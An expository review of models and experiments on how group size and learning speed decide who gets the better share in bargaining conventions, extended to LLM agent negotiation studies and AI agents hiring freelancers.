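Two groups of people can learn about each other at different speeds because one group is larger. Suppose a fifth of the people in a town belong to a minority and everybody deals with partners at random. Four out of five of a minority member's partners come from the majority, but only one in five of a majority member's partners comes from the minority. Minority members therefore gain experience of the other group four times as fast, and if people learn from experience, they also adapt to it about four times as fast.

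A minority that makes up a share s of the population adapts (1 − s)/s times as fast as the majority. The eightfold difference in earlier sections corresponds to a minority of one ninth, or about 11 per cent. A minority of 1 per cent adapts 99 times as fast as the majority.

The smaller group therefore adapts faster here, whereas the larger group did in the models with drift. Size matters here because it determines whom people meet. Philosophers who study social norms call it a cultural Red King effect when the minority more often ends up with the worse convention, and a cultural Red Queen effect when the minority more often ends up with the better one.

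### Adding an equal split

*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) first described the cultural version of the effect. In its model, people divide 10 units in a Nash demand game and can demand 4, 5 or 6. They deal with members of both groups, and a strategy consists of one demand for their own group and one for the other, which makes nine strategies. Strategies spread by a version of the replicator dynamics in which each group changes separately, as if people copied only successful members of their own group.

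Group size affects how fast a strategy spreads because it changes the average payoff. If conceding to the other group earns one unit more per meeting than claiming, it adds 0.8 to the average payoff of someone in a 20 per cent minority, but only 0.2 to that of someone in the majority. Conceding therefore spreads faster in the minority.

Bruner drew the starting mixes at random and let the groups adapt until they settled. When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60 per cent of the simulations ended with both groups demanding 5, and each group got the larger share in about 20 per cent. When one group was a minority of 1 per cent, the minority demanded 4 and the majority 6 in about 62 per cent of the simulations. The reverse happened in less than 7 per cent.

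These figures can be roughly reproduced without a simulation. The calculation is arithmetic on the payoffs and assumes that the minority adjusts at once. Let a, b and c be the shares of the majority that demand 4, 5 and 6 of the minority. A minority member gets

- 4 by demanding 4
- 5(a + b) by demanding 5
- 6a by demanding 6.

For the minority, demanding 5 beats demanding 4 only if more than 80 per cent of the majority demands 5 or less, and demanding 6 beats demanding 4 only if more than two thirds of the majority demands 4. If every mix of demands in the majority is equally likely, demanding 4 is best in 62 per cent of mixes, 5 in 30 per cent and 6 in 8 per cent. The majority then adapts to the minority's choice.

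Allowing an equal split hurts the fast side. When the only possible demands are 4 and 6, a fast side that adjusts at once wins from 33 per cent of starting mixes and loses from 67 per cent. Adding a demand of 5 cuts its wins to 8 per cent but its losses only to 62 per cent, and its average payoff falls from 4.7 to 4.5. People who demand 5 reach no agreement with those who demand 6 but still reach one with those who demand 4, so their presence makes demanding 6 riskier and leaves demanding 4 as safe as before.

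The same calculation for other demands shows where the advantage passes to the minority:

| Low and high demand | Minority gets the low share | Equal split | Minority gets the high share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 80% | 17% | 2% |
| 4 and 6 | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 3 and 7 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 2 and 8 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| 1 and 9 | 3% | 53% | 43% |

When people can also ask for half, the two unequal conventions are equally common at demands of about 2.7 and 7.3, a low-to-high ratio of 0.36. Without the equal split, the dividing line is a ratio of 0.5. Demands of 3 and 7 therefore favor the fast side if they are the only options, but the slow side if people can also ask for half.

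### Which results depend on the learning rule

Bruner then changed the model in several ways. In one variant, members of each group meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. The minority was as likely as before to get the worse convention. If the minority is a fifth of the population and everyone meets the other group a fifth less often, minority members meet the majority in 64 per cent of their encounters and majority members meet the minority in 16 per cent, so the ratio is still four to one. Minority members do earn more on average, because fewer of their meetings are with the majority, where they get the worse terms.

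Mistakes about who belongs to which group matter more. When the minority made up a quarter of the population, the disadvantage appeared only if people recognised each other's group correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. With more mistakes, the equal split became overwhelmingly likely.

The learning rule can remove the effect. Under the best-response dynamic, the same fraction of each group switches in every period to the demand that currently has the highest payoff. Both groups then adapt equally fast, and Bruner found no advantage for either. Under replicator dynamics and several similar rules, people switch faster when they have more to gain, so the majority adapts more slowly because its members meet the minority infrequently. Unequal numbers therefore produce unequal speeds only if people learn through their own encounters or respond to how much they could gain from them.

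Bruner also found a game in which the minority usually wins. Two people want to meet, one prefers the coffeehouse and the other the teahouse, and both would rather go to the less preferred place than miss each other. When the minority made up 5 per cent of the population, over 64 per cent of simulations ended with the groups meeting at the minority's favourite place. If the payoffs are 2 for the favourite place, 1 for the other and 0 for missing each other, this is the earlier game with k = 0. In that game the fast side wins from 60 per cent of starting mixes when it is eight times as fast, and from 67 per cent when it adjusts at once. A 5 per cent minority is 19 times as fast, so the rule predicts a figure between 60 and 67 per cent, which is consistent with Bruner's result.

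### Agents with memories

O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, tested whether the result holds in a quite different model. It has 10, 20 or 100 agents, with 50 to 90 per cent of them in the larger group. In each round, two randomly chosen agents play a Nash demand game over 10 units, in which each can demand a low amount, 5 or a high amount. Each agent remembers the most recent demands it has met from each group, between 2 and 20 depending on the simulation. It makes whichever demand would have earned the most against those it remembers, or chooses at random if it remembers none.

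Agents in this model do not copy one another. Minority agents adapt faster because their memories of the other group fill up and turn over faster. With 18 agents in one group and 2 in the other, each minority agent collects nine memories of the other group for every one that a majority agent collects. This is why the effect can appear here, even though Bruner found none in a variant where agents also give a best response. Agents in that variant respond to the behavior of the whole population, which everyone can observe equally well.

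If agents never make mistakes, each simulation ends in either the equal split or one of the two unequal conventions. With low demands of 3, 4 and 4.5, O'Connor found that the majority gets the high share more often, for every group size and memory length she tried. With low demands of 1 and 2, the minority gets it more often. The reversal therefore lies between low demands of 2 and 3, where the ratios of low to high demand are 0.25 and 0.43. The arithmetic above gives a ratio of 0.36, which is within this range.

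The effect is lopsided. With demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, O'Connor found it nearly certain for some group sizes that the larger group ends up with the high share. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, the equal split is the most common outcome whatever the group sizes, and the minority's advantage is small. (In 2019 O'Connor replaced two figures, which had shown results for a high demand of 6.5 instead of 5.5. The correction did not alter the main claims.)

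The random first moves explain much of this. Against partners who choose each of the three demands a third of the time, the low demand L always succeeds and earns L, a demand of 5 succeeds two thirds of the time and earns 3.3 on average, and the high demand H succeeds a third of the time and earns H/3 on average. Since H is less than 10, the high demand always earns less than a demand of 5. The minority's best opening reply is therefore L if L is above 3.3 and 5 if it is below. To reach the high share, minority agents need to meet several partners in a row who demand L early on. The minority's odds at 1 and 9 are better in the table above because they were calculated with very uneven starting mixes as likely as even ones.

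O'Connor also ran simulations in which agents make a random mistake 10 per cent of the time, so that a population can move from one convention to another. She measured how much time the groups spent near each convention, and again the majority did better with high values of L and the minority with low ones.

### Caution, suspicion and earlier norms

Several realistic additions to the model help the majority. One is risk aversion, which means that each extra unit is worth less to a person than the one before. O'Connor represents it by giving a share of x units the value 3 ln(x + 1), so a share of 8 is worth only twice as much as a share of 2, instead of four times as much. The ratio of the low demand's value to the high demand's is therefore one half, which is above the point where the advantage passes to the majority. In her simulations, the minority's advantage at these demands became a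 disadvantage.

The same thing happens with a finer choice of demands. When agents could demand any whole number from 1 to 9, O'Connor found a slight advantage for the minority. The small size of the advantage is not surprising, because against partners who choose all nine demands equally often, demanding 5 earns the most and 4 and 6 tie for second. With risk-averse agents, the best reply to the same partners is 3, closely followed by 4. Minority agents moved towards low demands first, and the majority got more in the simulations.

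Suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. Suppose an agent meeting the other group for the first time demands the high share with probability α and otherwise picks a demand at random. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, demanding the low share becomes the best reply once α exceeds 0.1. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, the threshold is 0.4. O'Connor's simulations with a 90 per cent majority fit these thresholds. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, the majority ended up with the high share in about 20 per cent of simulations without suspicion and about 85 per cent at the highest level of suspicion. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, the minority's advantage turned into a disadvantage as α rose. Both groups are equally suspicious in these simulations, so the majority's gain comes from its slower learning.

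In O'Connor's simulations of earlier norms, with probability β, majority agents start with the high demand and minority agents with the low one, as they might if women or black people entered a profession in which white men had long expected to get more. A higher β helped the majority. But such a norm would favour the majority even if both groups learned equally fast, because many minority agents make the low demand from the start. If the low and high demands are 3 and 7, for example, a majority agent's best reply is to demand 7 once β exceeds one third. O'Connor varied β with the majority fixed at 90 per cent, so her results do not separate the effects of the norm and of learning speed.

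A majority advantage can also come from who is connected to whom. O'Connor reports work with Hannah Rubin in which agents play with their neighbours in a network. Each link between the groups joins one minority agent to one majority agent, so minority agents have more of these links on average. Minority agents were more likely to end up with the low share when the low demand was above 3. A minority advantage did not appear at lower values, because the groups nearly always reached the equal split.

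O'Connor also recounts two results about memory and information rather than group size. Peyton Young proved that if two groups bargain over finely divided shares and rarely make mistakes, the group whose members remember fewer past deals does worse in the long run. A person with a short memory changes course after a few unusual demands, while one with a long memory takes little notice of them. Edoardo Gallo obtained a similar result for groups whose members exchange information through networks, and in his experiment with people the less connected groups did worse on average. These long-run results favour the less reactive side without the condition on the size of the demands that applies in the short run.

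### When conflict is costly

Failure to agree costs nothing in these games except the missed deal. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, studied bargaining in which it can do real damage. Their agents play the Hawk-Dove game over a resource worth V:

| | Partner plays Dove | Partner plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove (concede)** | V/2 | 0 |
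| **Hawk (claim)** | V | (V − C)/2 |

Each cell gives the payoff of the player on the left, and C is the cost of a fight. Amadae and Watts kept V at 10 and varied C from 11.11 to 100, so V/C fell from 0.9 to 0.1. They simulated 200 agents, with 10 to 90 per cent in one group. Agents remember every encounter with the other group and choose whichever move would have done best against those partners.

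The tipping-point rule makes a clear prediction here. Claiming against a Dove gains V/2, and claiming against a Hawk risks (C − V)/2, so the tipping point is

x\* = risk / (risk + gain) = 1 − V/C.

V/C is one half when the cost C is 20, twice V. The slow majority should have the advantage above that cost, and the fast minority below it. Amadae and Watts found the switch at exactly V/C = 0.5, where neither group had an advantage, whatever their sizes. Majorities dominated when C was higher relative to V, and minorities when it was lower.

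In the Nash demand game, the slow side had the advantage only in conventions that are nearly fair. In Hawk-Dove, the winner takes all 10 units and the loser gets nothing, but the slow side still has the advantage if the losses from a fight are large enough. At C = 100, for example, two Hawks lose 45 each.

Amadae and Watts also varied what agents do when they first meet the other group and have no memories of it. Besides fixed opening moves, they tried having agents expect half of the other group to play Hawk and choose the best reply.

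| First move towards the other group | Costly fights (C above 20) | Cheap fights (C below 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk with probability V/C | Majority ahead | Minority ahead |
| Hawk half of the time | Majority clearly ahead | Minority clearly ahead |
| Always Hawk | Majority ahead | Majority ahead, except at C = 11.11 |
| Always Dove | Minority ahead, except at C = 100 | Minority ahead |
| Best reply to an expected half of Hawks | Minority ahead, except at C = 100 | Majority ahead, except at C = 11.11 |

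If everyone starts as a Hawk, both groups have reason to switch to Dove, and if everyone starts as a Dove, both have reason to switch to Hawk. In either case the minority switches first. If half start as Hawks and half as Doves, the outcome depends on whether x\* is above or below one half, so this start gives the clearest pattern. Agents who expect half of their opponents to play Hawk all open with Dove when fights do a lot of damage and with Hawk when they do little, which reverses the result.

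The exceptions at the extreme costs probably arise because agents learn from only a few encounters. At C = 100, an agent concedes if more than a tenth of its remembered partners were Hawks, so one Hawk among its first nine partners is enough to make it concede. Minority agents meet more partners, so they are likely to meet a Hawk sooner.

Amadae and Watts ran every combination of opening moves for the two groups. Each group did better by opening more aggressively, regardless of its size or how damaging a fight was. If both became more aggressive by the same amount, the majority tended to gain more. Like O'Connor's results on suspicion, this suggests that mutual distrust at first contact disadvantages the smaller group.

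### How much this explains

None of these models uses data on actual groups. Bruner says he has shown only that minority status alone could lead to worse terms, and does not claim that it causes most real disadvantage. O'Connor goes further in her 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*. In the chapter *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King*, she discusses where the effect might matter in real bargaining and considers people who belong to more than one minority.

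Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, argue that the book overstates the importance of the effect, which O'Connor presents as showing how little it takes to produce inequality between groups. They reply that a difference in size is not enough, since the result also requires particular payoffs and a particular way of learning, and slightly different payoffs can give the minority a systematic advantage. They point to cases such as apartheid, in which a small group oppressed a large one, and consider power and historical precedent more plausible causes of most real inequality.

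The second objection is stronger than the first for historical cases. A minority that rules by force does not need to learn faster, and in the models with unequal fallbacks, a modest advantage in power can outweigh a large difference in learning speed. Under the first objection, the effect can still occur where the payoffs fit. Identifying such cases requires estimates of the payoffs and of how people behave at first contact, which neither O'Connor nor Amadae and Watts measured in any real case.

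### A test with people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested in an experiment whether people behave as the models predict. They held 14 sessions with eight participants each, 112 people in total. In every session, the software put six people in one group and two in the other and paired people only across groups. The two minority members played in all 100 rounds, while each majority member played in about 33. In each round, each player chose 4 or 6. Players got what they chose unless both chose 6, in which case they got nothing.

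Mohseni and colleagues left out the option of 5 because people in laboratories tend to favour fair splits. They did not tell participants that there were groups, so prejudice and group loyalty could play no part. Each participant received $7 plus the average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly chosen rounds. Ten sessions took place online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and four in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine.

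In the first 20 rounds, the rates at which the two groups chose 4 differed by only 2 percentage points. In the last 20, minority members chose 4 in 69 per cent of their decisions and majority members in 50 per cent. The minority conceded more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions, and by more than 25 percentage points in seven of those. The majority conceded more often by that margin in only one session.

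The statistical support is weak. Mohseni and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the gap in the last 20 rounds, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 4 per cent of such experiments if group size had no effect. Their reported average gap of 0.19 and variance of 0.14 give this value in a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.08. The session figures, as printed, have a slightly larger average gap, 0.21, and give just under 0.05 in a two-sided test. If we count only which group conceded more in each session, nine or more of the 14 sessions would go the predicted way by chance about 21 per cent of the time. The growth of the gap from the first 20 rounds to the last 20 has a p-value of 0.027. Mohseni and colleagues put the power of the main test at 0.58, so an experiment of this size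 would miss a real effect as large as theirs about 42 per cent of the time. They call the result suggestive.

Few sessions reached anything like a convention. In one, minority members chose 4 every time during the last 20 rounds and majority members did so only 8 per cent of the time, but in most sessions both groups kept mixing their choices. Average payoffs help to explain the mixing. Against partners who concede 69 per cent of the time, choosing 6 earns 4.14, barely more than the certain 4 from conceding, so the majority as a whole had little reason to choose 6. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that some majority members also avoided risk, or disliked getting more than their partner.

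The experiment could not test the reversal because it used demands of 4 and 6, for which the models predict that the minority loses. In a version with demands of 2 and 8, the minority should learn to make the larger demand first and end up with the larger share.

Such a version would also rule out a simpler explanation, that people become more cautious the longer they play any game of this kind. By the end, minority members had played three times as many rounds as majority members, so growing caution would have led them to concede more at 4 and 6 even if nobody had been responding to the other side's behaviour. At 2 and 8, growing caution would still lead the minority to concede more, while the tipping-point rule predicts that it would concede less.

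## Experiments on AI agents that bargain and form conventions

An AI agent's bargaining can change in three ways. The agent can respond to what the other party says during a negotiation, it can remember past encounters and act differently in the next one, or its developer can retrain it. Only memory and retraining change how a population of agents treats new partners, which is the kind of adaptation in the models above. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 cover all three, but most measure how agents settle on a convention or how well they negotiate, and hardly any vary how fast one side learns.

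### Conventions formed through memory

In a naming game, two agents each pick a name from a list and both gain if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each population had 24 agents based on the same model, which was one of three versions of Meta's Llama or a version of Anthropic's Claude. The agents met in random pairs and chose among ten letters. Each remembered its last five encounters, and gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. With every model, the whole population ended up using one letter, although the instructions never mentioned a population.

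The agents reacted quickly. In a version with two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if its first encounter had been a match, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had been a mismatch.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to overturn the convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the population (1 agent of 48) to 67 per cent (16 of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. One Llama 3.1 population dropped its convention without any of these added agents, because its members leaned towards the other letter.

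Later work confirms that there is no single threshold at which a committed minority can overturn a convention. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, tested four open language models on every pairing of eight words for emotions, using a mathematical model of large populations that they had checked against simulations. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair, the thresholds were 21 and 29 per cent. They compare these with a threshold of 25 per cent in a laboratory experiment with people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate a threshold for only seven of twelve models. Two tipped at 20 per cent and five needed at least 30, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 per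 cent.

The same benchmark shows that agreement need not involve any learning. Six of the models reached a convention as early as the test could detect one. In the five of these with detailed records, the agents already shared a habit of choosing the first name in the list before they met. They matched on that name in each of the first 20 encounters, although agents choosing at random among ten names would rarely match.

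These games cannot show a Red King or Red Queen effect, because they have only one population and both players in a match earn the same. But they show that agents can form and abandon conventions through memory alone, and that a model's built-in biases can shift the tipping point as much as payoffs do. Any bargaining experiment with language models has to control for those biases, for example by shuffling the order and labels of the options.

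### Dividing a sum over repeated rounds

In the ultimatum game, one party proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a ten-round version played by 300 pairs of language-model agents with personal profiles drawn from survey data. The average offer fell from 40.0 out of 100 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals rose to 19 per cent in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2 per cent, as proposers learned to offer less and responders learned to accept it. The proposers ended with more, but they also had the stronger role, and the experiment did not vary how fast either side learned.

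In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games, most of them over five to twenty rounds. In Nash demand games, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent of the total, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When different models played each other, average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent. An agent that would demand 35 per cent would probably choose 4 if its only options were 4 and 6 out of 10, so a population of such agents would start with many conceders.

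There is less evidence on people who bargain with AI agents over many rounds. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people with language models in a game of trading chips, but people played only with people and models only with models, so neither could adapt to the other. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the groups of people and the groups of models created similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that their partners usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more proposals refused.

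In the GLEE data set, people bargain with a language model by alternating offers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses GLEE along with two games in which 195 people played ten rounds against strategies that researchers had computed in advance from GPT-4. The AI side's strategy was fixed in those two games, so only the people could learn. The purpose was to test how well models predict human choices, not to find out which side earned more.

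### Bargaining skill

An agent can also get more because it is a more skilled negotiator, meaning it can get a better deal from the same position with the same information. Either skill or faster adaptation could leave AI agents with the larger share, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which one caused it.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates skill from the advantage of a role by letting two OpenAI models swap roles in a supply-chain negotiation:

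| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |

The stronger model gets 62 per cent of the total as seller and 55 per cent as buyer, and the total is about $1,500 in both cases. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study of price negotiations between agents, found a similar pattern. Larger models got better prices as both sellers and buyers, OpenAI's o3 did best overall, and the choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model.

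The clearest case with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The average price was about $20. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. People with Haiku did not notice the disadvantage, and rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

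Speed cannot explain this gap. The software picked agents at random to take their turns, so neither model could gain by answering sooner, and nobody retrained the agents during the week.

Adaptation within a conversation can also be weak, and a better fallback can raise a side's share only if its agents act on it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate a price between $225,000 and $235,000, and in some scenarios told them that one party had a good fallback and plenty of time, or a poor fallback and little time. In three of the four sets of results, the median price was the same whether the seller was in the strong or the weak position. Most models opened with an extreme figure and stayed close to it.

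### Retraining

Retraining can change an agent much more than a conversation does. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to sell to several possible buyers. The model earned an average reward of 0.580, while the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning, earned 0.123. The paper attributes the gap partly to the agreeable manner that ordinary training gives a model, which is a disadvantage in bargaining. This is again a gain in skill. The experiment would test speed of adaptation only if the buyers could also retrain, at a different rate.

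Retraining can also change strategies for reasons unrelated to the payoffs from bargaining. Affonso compared successive generations of small models from the same companies in cooperation games. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 per cent in the GPT-4o generation to 1.5 per cent in the GPT-5 generation, while that of Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. When many agents run on one model, such an update changes the whole population's behaviour at once. The replicator equations do not include jumps like this, which could push a population past its tipping point in either direction.

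### Algorithms that learn at different speeds

The closest thing to a direct test uses simpler learning algorithms. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2026) pairs two algorithms in a game where each has a different preferred meeting place. A player gets 1 for meeting at its preferred place, 0.1 for meeting at the other, and nothing if the two go to different places. Both algorithms raise the probability of options that would have done well so far. One consists of two copies of the other and splits what it learns between them, so it learns about half as fast.

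In 100 runs of 1,000 turns, the fast algorithm's average payoff was 0.70 per turn and the slow one's was 0.36. These payoffs imply that they met at the fast algorithm's favourite place in about 67 per cent of turns and at the slow one's in about 29 per cent. Xu and colleagues then raised the slow algorithm's learning rate to match the fast one's. Over 1,000 runs, the averages were 0.53 and 0.55, so the fast algorithm's advantage had come from learning faster.

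The result agrees with the tipping-point rule. Claiming here means going to one's favourite place. It gains 1 against a partner that concedes and loses only 0.1 against one that claims, so the tipping point is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Both algorithms start with an even mix, far above that, so both move towards claiming and the fast one gets there first. The replicator equations predict that the fast one would win every time, but it won less often in the simulations. This is probably because a single early move by the partner can double an algorithm's odds of choosing one option over the other, so chance has a large effect on the outcome.

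A side that does not learn can still win. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) paired AI agents that learn by trial and error with simulated people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In a game of the same kind, simulated people who knew the payoffs from the start and did not learn got the outcome they preferred. This is consistent with the result of Xu and colleagues because the starting mix differs. A learner that begins with an even mix gives its partner good reason to claim, but the partner of a player that always claims can do no better than concede. Real people may be less steady than these simulated ones.

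Four other studies come close to the question but vary something else:

- *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) trained two identical agents to get past each other. One learned to go straight ahead and the other to give way, and the roles depended on which one happened to find the reward first.
- *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) varied how strongly an algorithm tries to influence its opponent's learning, with the learning rate itself held constant. In the game of chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, a middling setting beat both higher and lower ones.
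- *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) let two algorithms learn about each other during a repeated Nash demand game. Both earned more than when neither learned, but they learned in the same way.
- Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, did vary learning rates, but within a single simulated population of 2,500 that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When all agents learned at the same rate, they ended up never cooperating. When the rates differed, with the same average, they ended up cooperating most of the time, because the slow learners kept returning cooperation for long enough.

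### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023) provide field data on speed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, which follows the hourly prices of five large American online retailers. Some retailers changed prices weekly, others daily or within the hour. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown report that the fast retailers react to slower rivals' price changes and charge substantially less. The fast side therefore adapts to the slow side, as in the models. A Brookings article on the same research, *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, describes the fast retailers' speed as a competitive advantage.

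The mechanism differs from the one in bargaining, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two shops sells 100 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and that the goods cost the shops nothing. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 66.7 and earns 4,444. If one shop is slow and knows that the other will respond to its price, the slow shop charges 71.4 and earns 4,464, while the fast one charges 67.9 and earns 4,605. Both gain at the customers' expense, and the fast shop gains more because it can undercut a price its rival has already set. Brown and MacKay likewise conclude from their model that such algorithms can raise prices generally.

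In the bargaining games, by contrast, a party that has visibly fixed its claim has the advantage. The retail data also cover prices, not profits, and do not prove that speed caused the lower prices, since a retailer with low costs could both charge less and afford better software.

### A test that would separate speed from skill

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the learning speed of two populations in a bargaining game. Xu and colleagues varied the speeds of two individual algorithms, in one game whose payoffs favour the fast side. The experiment with human groups of unequal size used only demands of 4 and 6, for which the slow side should win. A test of the reversal needs some payoffs that favour the fast side and some that favour the slow side.

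An experiment could use two populations of 50 agents that all run on the same model with the same instructions, so that neither population has more skill. In each round, the software pairs every agent with a random, anonymous member of the other population. Each agent sees only its recent partners' demands and, without conversation, chooses between a low and a high demand that add up to 10. The experimenter sets each population's speed by deciding how often its agents may reconsider. For example, agents in the fast population might choose again in 80 per cent of rounds and those in the slow population in 10 per cent, repeating their last demand in the other rounds.

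Half of the runs would use demands of 4 and 6, and half would use demands of 2 and 8, so that the low demands fall on either side of the boundary at 10/3. The experimenter would also assign the first demands so that the runs cover all starting mixes evenly. The table gives the share of runs that the fast side should win if it adapts eight times as fast as the other. These shares are calculated from the payoffs, both for agents that copy successful strategies (the replicator equations) and for agents that pick the best reply whenever they may reconsider.

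| Demands | Tipping point | Copying success | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 40% | 35% |
| 2 and 8 | 0.25 | 66% | 73% |

If speed made no difference, every figure would be 50 per cent. About 200 runs with demands of 4 and 6, and about 75 with demands of 2 and 8, would each give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if the more cautious figures are right. Runs in which both sides reconsider equally often would show whether the model itself favours one of the demands.

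The same design can separate the effects of speed and skill when the two sides differ. If people play against AI agents, the experimenter can let the agents reconsider freely in some sessions, and in others only as often as people actually change their demands. An advantage from speed should shrink when the agents slow down and become a disadvantage when the available demands change from 2 and 8 to 4 and 6, while an advantage from skill should remain after both changes.

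## Which conditions hold between AI agents and people

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to check the conditions, because strangers there make many similar deals and AI agents have begun to take part. In August 2026, Upwork, a large marketplace, announced a service through which a client's AI agent can post a job, find a shortlist of freelancers and draft an offer (Upwork, 2026). A freelancer's agent can look for suitable jobs and draft proposals. In March, the chief executive had said in Semafor's *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* that agents were already trying to hire people on the site, but in small volume, and that "they're not very good at it today". On a smaller site called RentAHuman, an agent searches for a worker, books them and pays from its own digital wallet, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

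Nobody appears to have measured payoffs or learning speeds in these markets. Some findings bear on individual conditions, but any statement about who would win is an inference from the models.

### Two jobs with the same two prices

Suppose AI agents buy work for clients from human freelancers, and a job has two customary prices, $90 and $110. An agent claims by insisting on $90 and concedes by paying $110 if it has to. A freelancer claims by holding out for $110 and concedes by accepting $90. If both claim, there is no deal. At the start, half of each side claims, and the agents adapt eight times as fast as the freelancers.

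This invented example has two versions that differ only in what the job is worth. In both, the two sides split the gain from the deal, measured in 10 equal units.

| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the client | $150 | $112.50 |
| Least the freelancer would accept | $50 | $87.50 |
| Gain from a deal | $100 | $25 |
| Client's and freelancer's units at $90 | 6 and 4 | 9 and 1 |
| Client's and freelancer's units at $110 | 4 and 6 | 1 and 9 |
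| Tipping point | 67% | 11% |
| Price once both sides settle | $110 | $90 |

In the first job, someone who claims gets 6 units from half of their partners, an average of 3, while someone who concedes always gets 4, so both sides start to concede more. By the time two thirds of the agents concede, the share of freelancers who concede has risen only from 50 to 51 per cent. Freelancers now earn more by claiming, and the price settles at $110.

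In the second job, claiming brings an average of 4.5 units and conceding brings 1, so both sides claim more often. By the time only 11 per cent of agents concede, 47 per cent of freelancers are still willing to. Nearly all the agents then insist on $90, and the freelancers give in.

The prices, speeds and starting mixes are the same in both jobs. The winner changes because a $20 price difference is a fifth of the gain in the first job and four fifths in the second. Competition tends to shrink the gain from any one deal, since the client can find somebody almost as good and the freelancer can find somebody who pays almost as much. Crowded markets may therefore favour the fast side even if prices vary little.

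In the demand game behind these figures, if both sides concede, each gets only its low demand and part of the gain goes unused. A real client and freelancer would probably agree on $100 instead. With that change, the tipping points are 80 and 20 per cent, and the same sides still win. Making $100 a third customary price has a larger effect. Suppose a third of the freelancers start at each price and the agents adjust at once. The agents still accept $110 in the first job, but in the second they settle on $100, which splits the gain equally.

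### What a failed deal costs

The example assumes that nobody gets anything without a deal. If an agent in the first job can do the work itself to a standard worth 3 units, that fallback lowers its tipping point to one third, as in the earlier game with demands of 4 and 6. Half of the freelancers already accept $90, so the agents insist on that price and win however fast or slowly they adapt.

Being able to try again while losing little has a similar effect. Suppose the client loses a tenth of the deal's value with each failed attempt. An agent that fails with one freelancer can still settle for 4 units with the next, which is worth 3.6 after the loss. This fallback lowers the tipping point in the first job from 67 to 17 per cent. By the same formula, the tipping point is below one half whenever a failed attempt loses the client less than half of the deal's value. Software can contact the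 next freelancer at almost no cost, so this condition seems easy to meet unless the job is urgent. A freelancer loses more, because each attempt takes time and Upwork's freelancers have to buy credits to apply for jobs.

The evidence on clients' alternatives is mixed. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses Upwork contracts to measure how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predict which of them clients want. It compares types of work more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the more exposed types, profile information came to matter less and price more. This may mean that clients now see these freelancers as easier to replace, which would raise the clients' fallback. However, the study measures demand for freelancers, not what a client gets when a negotiation fails.

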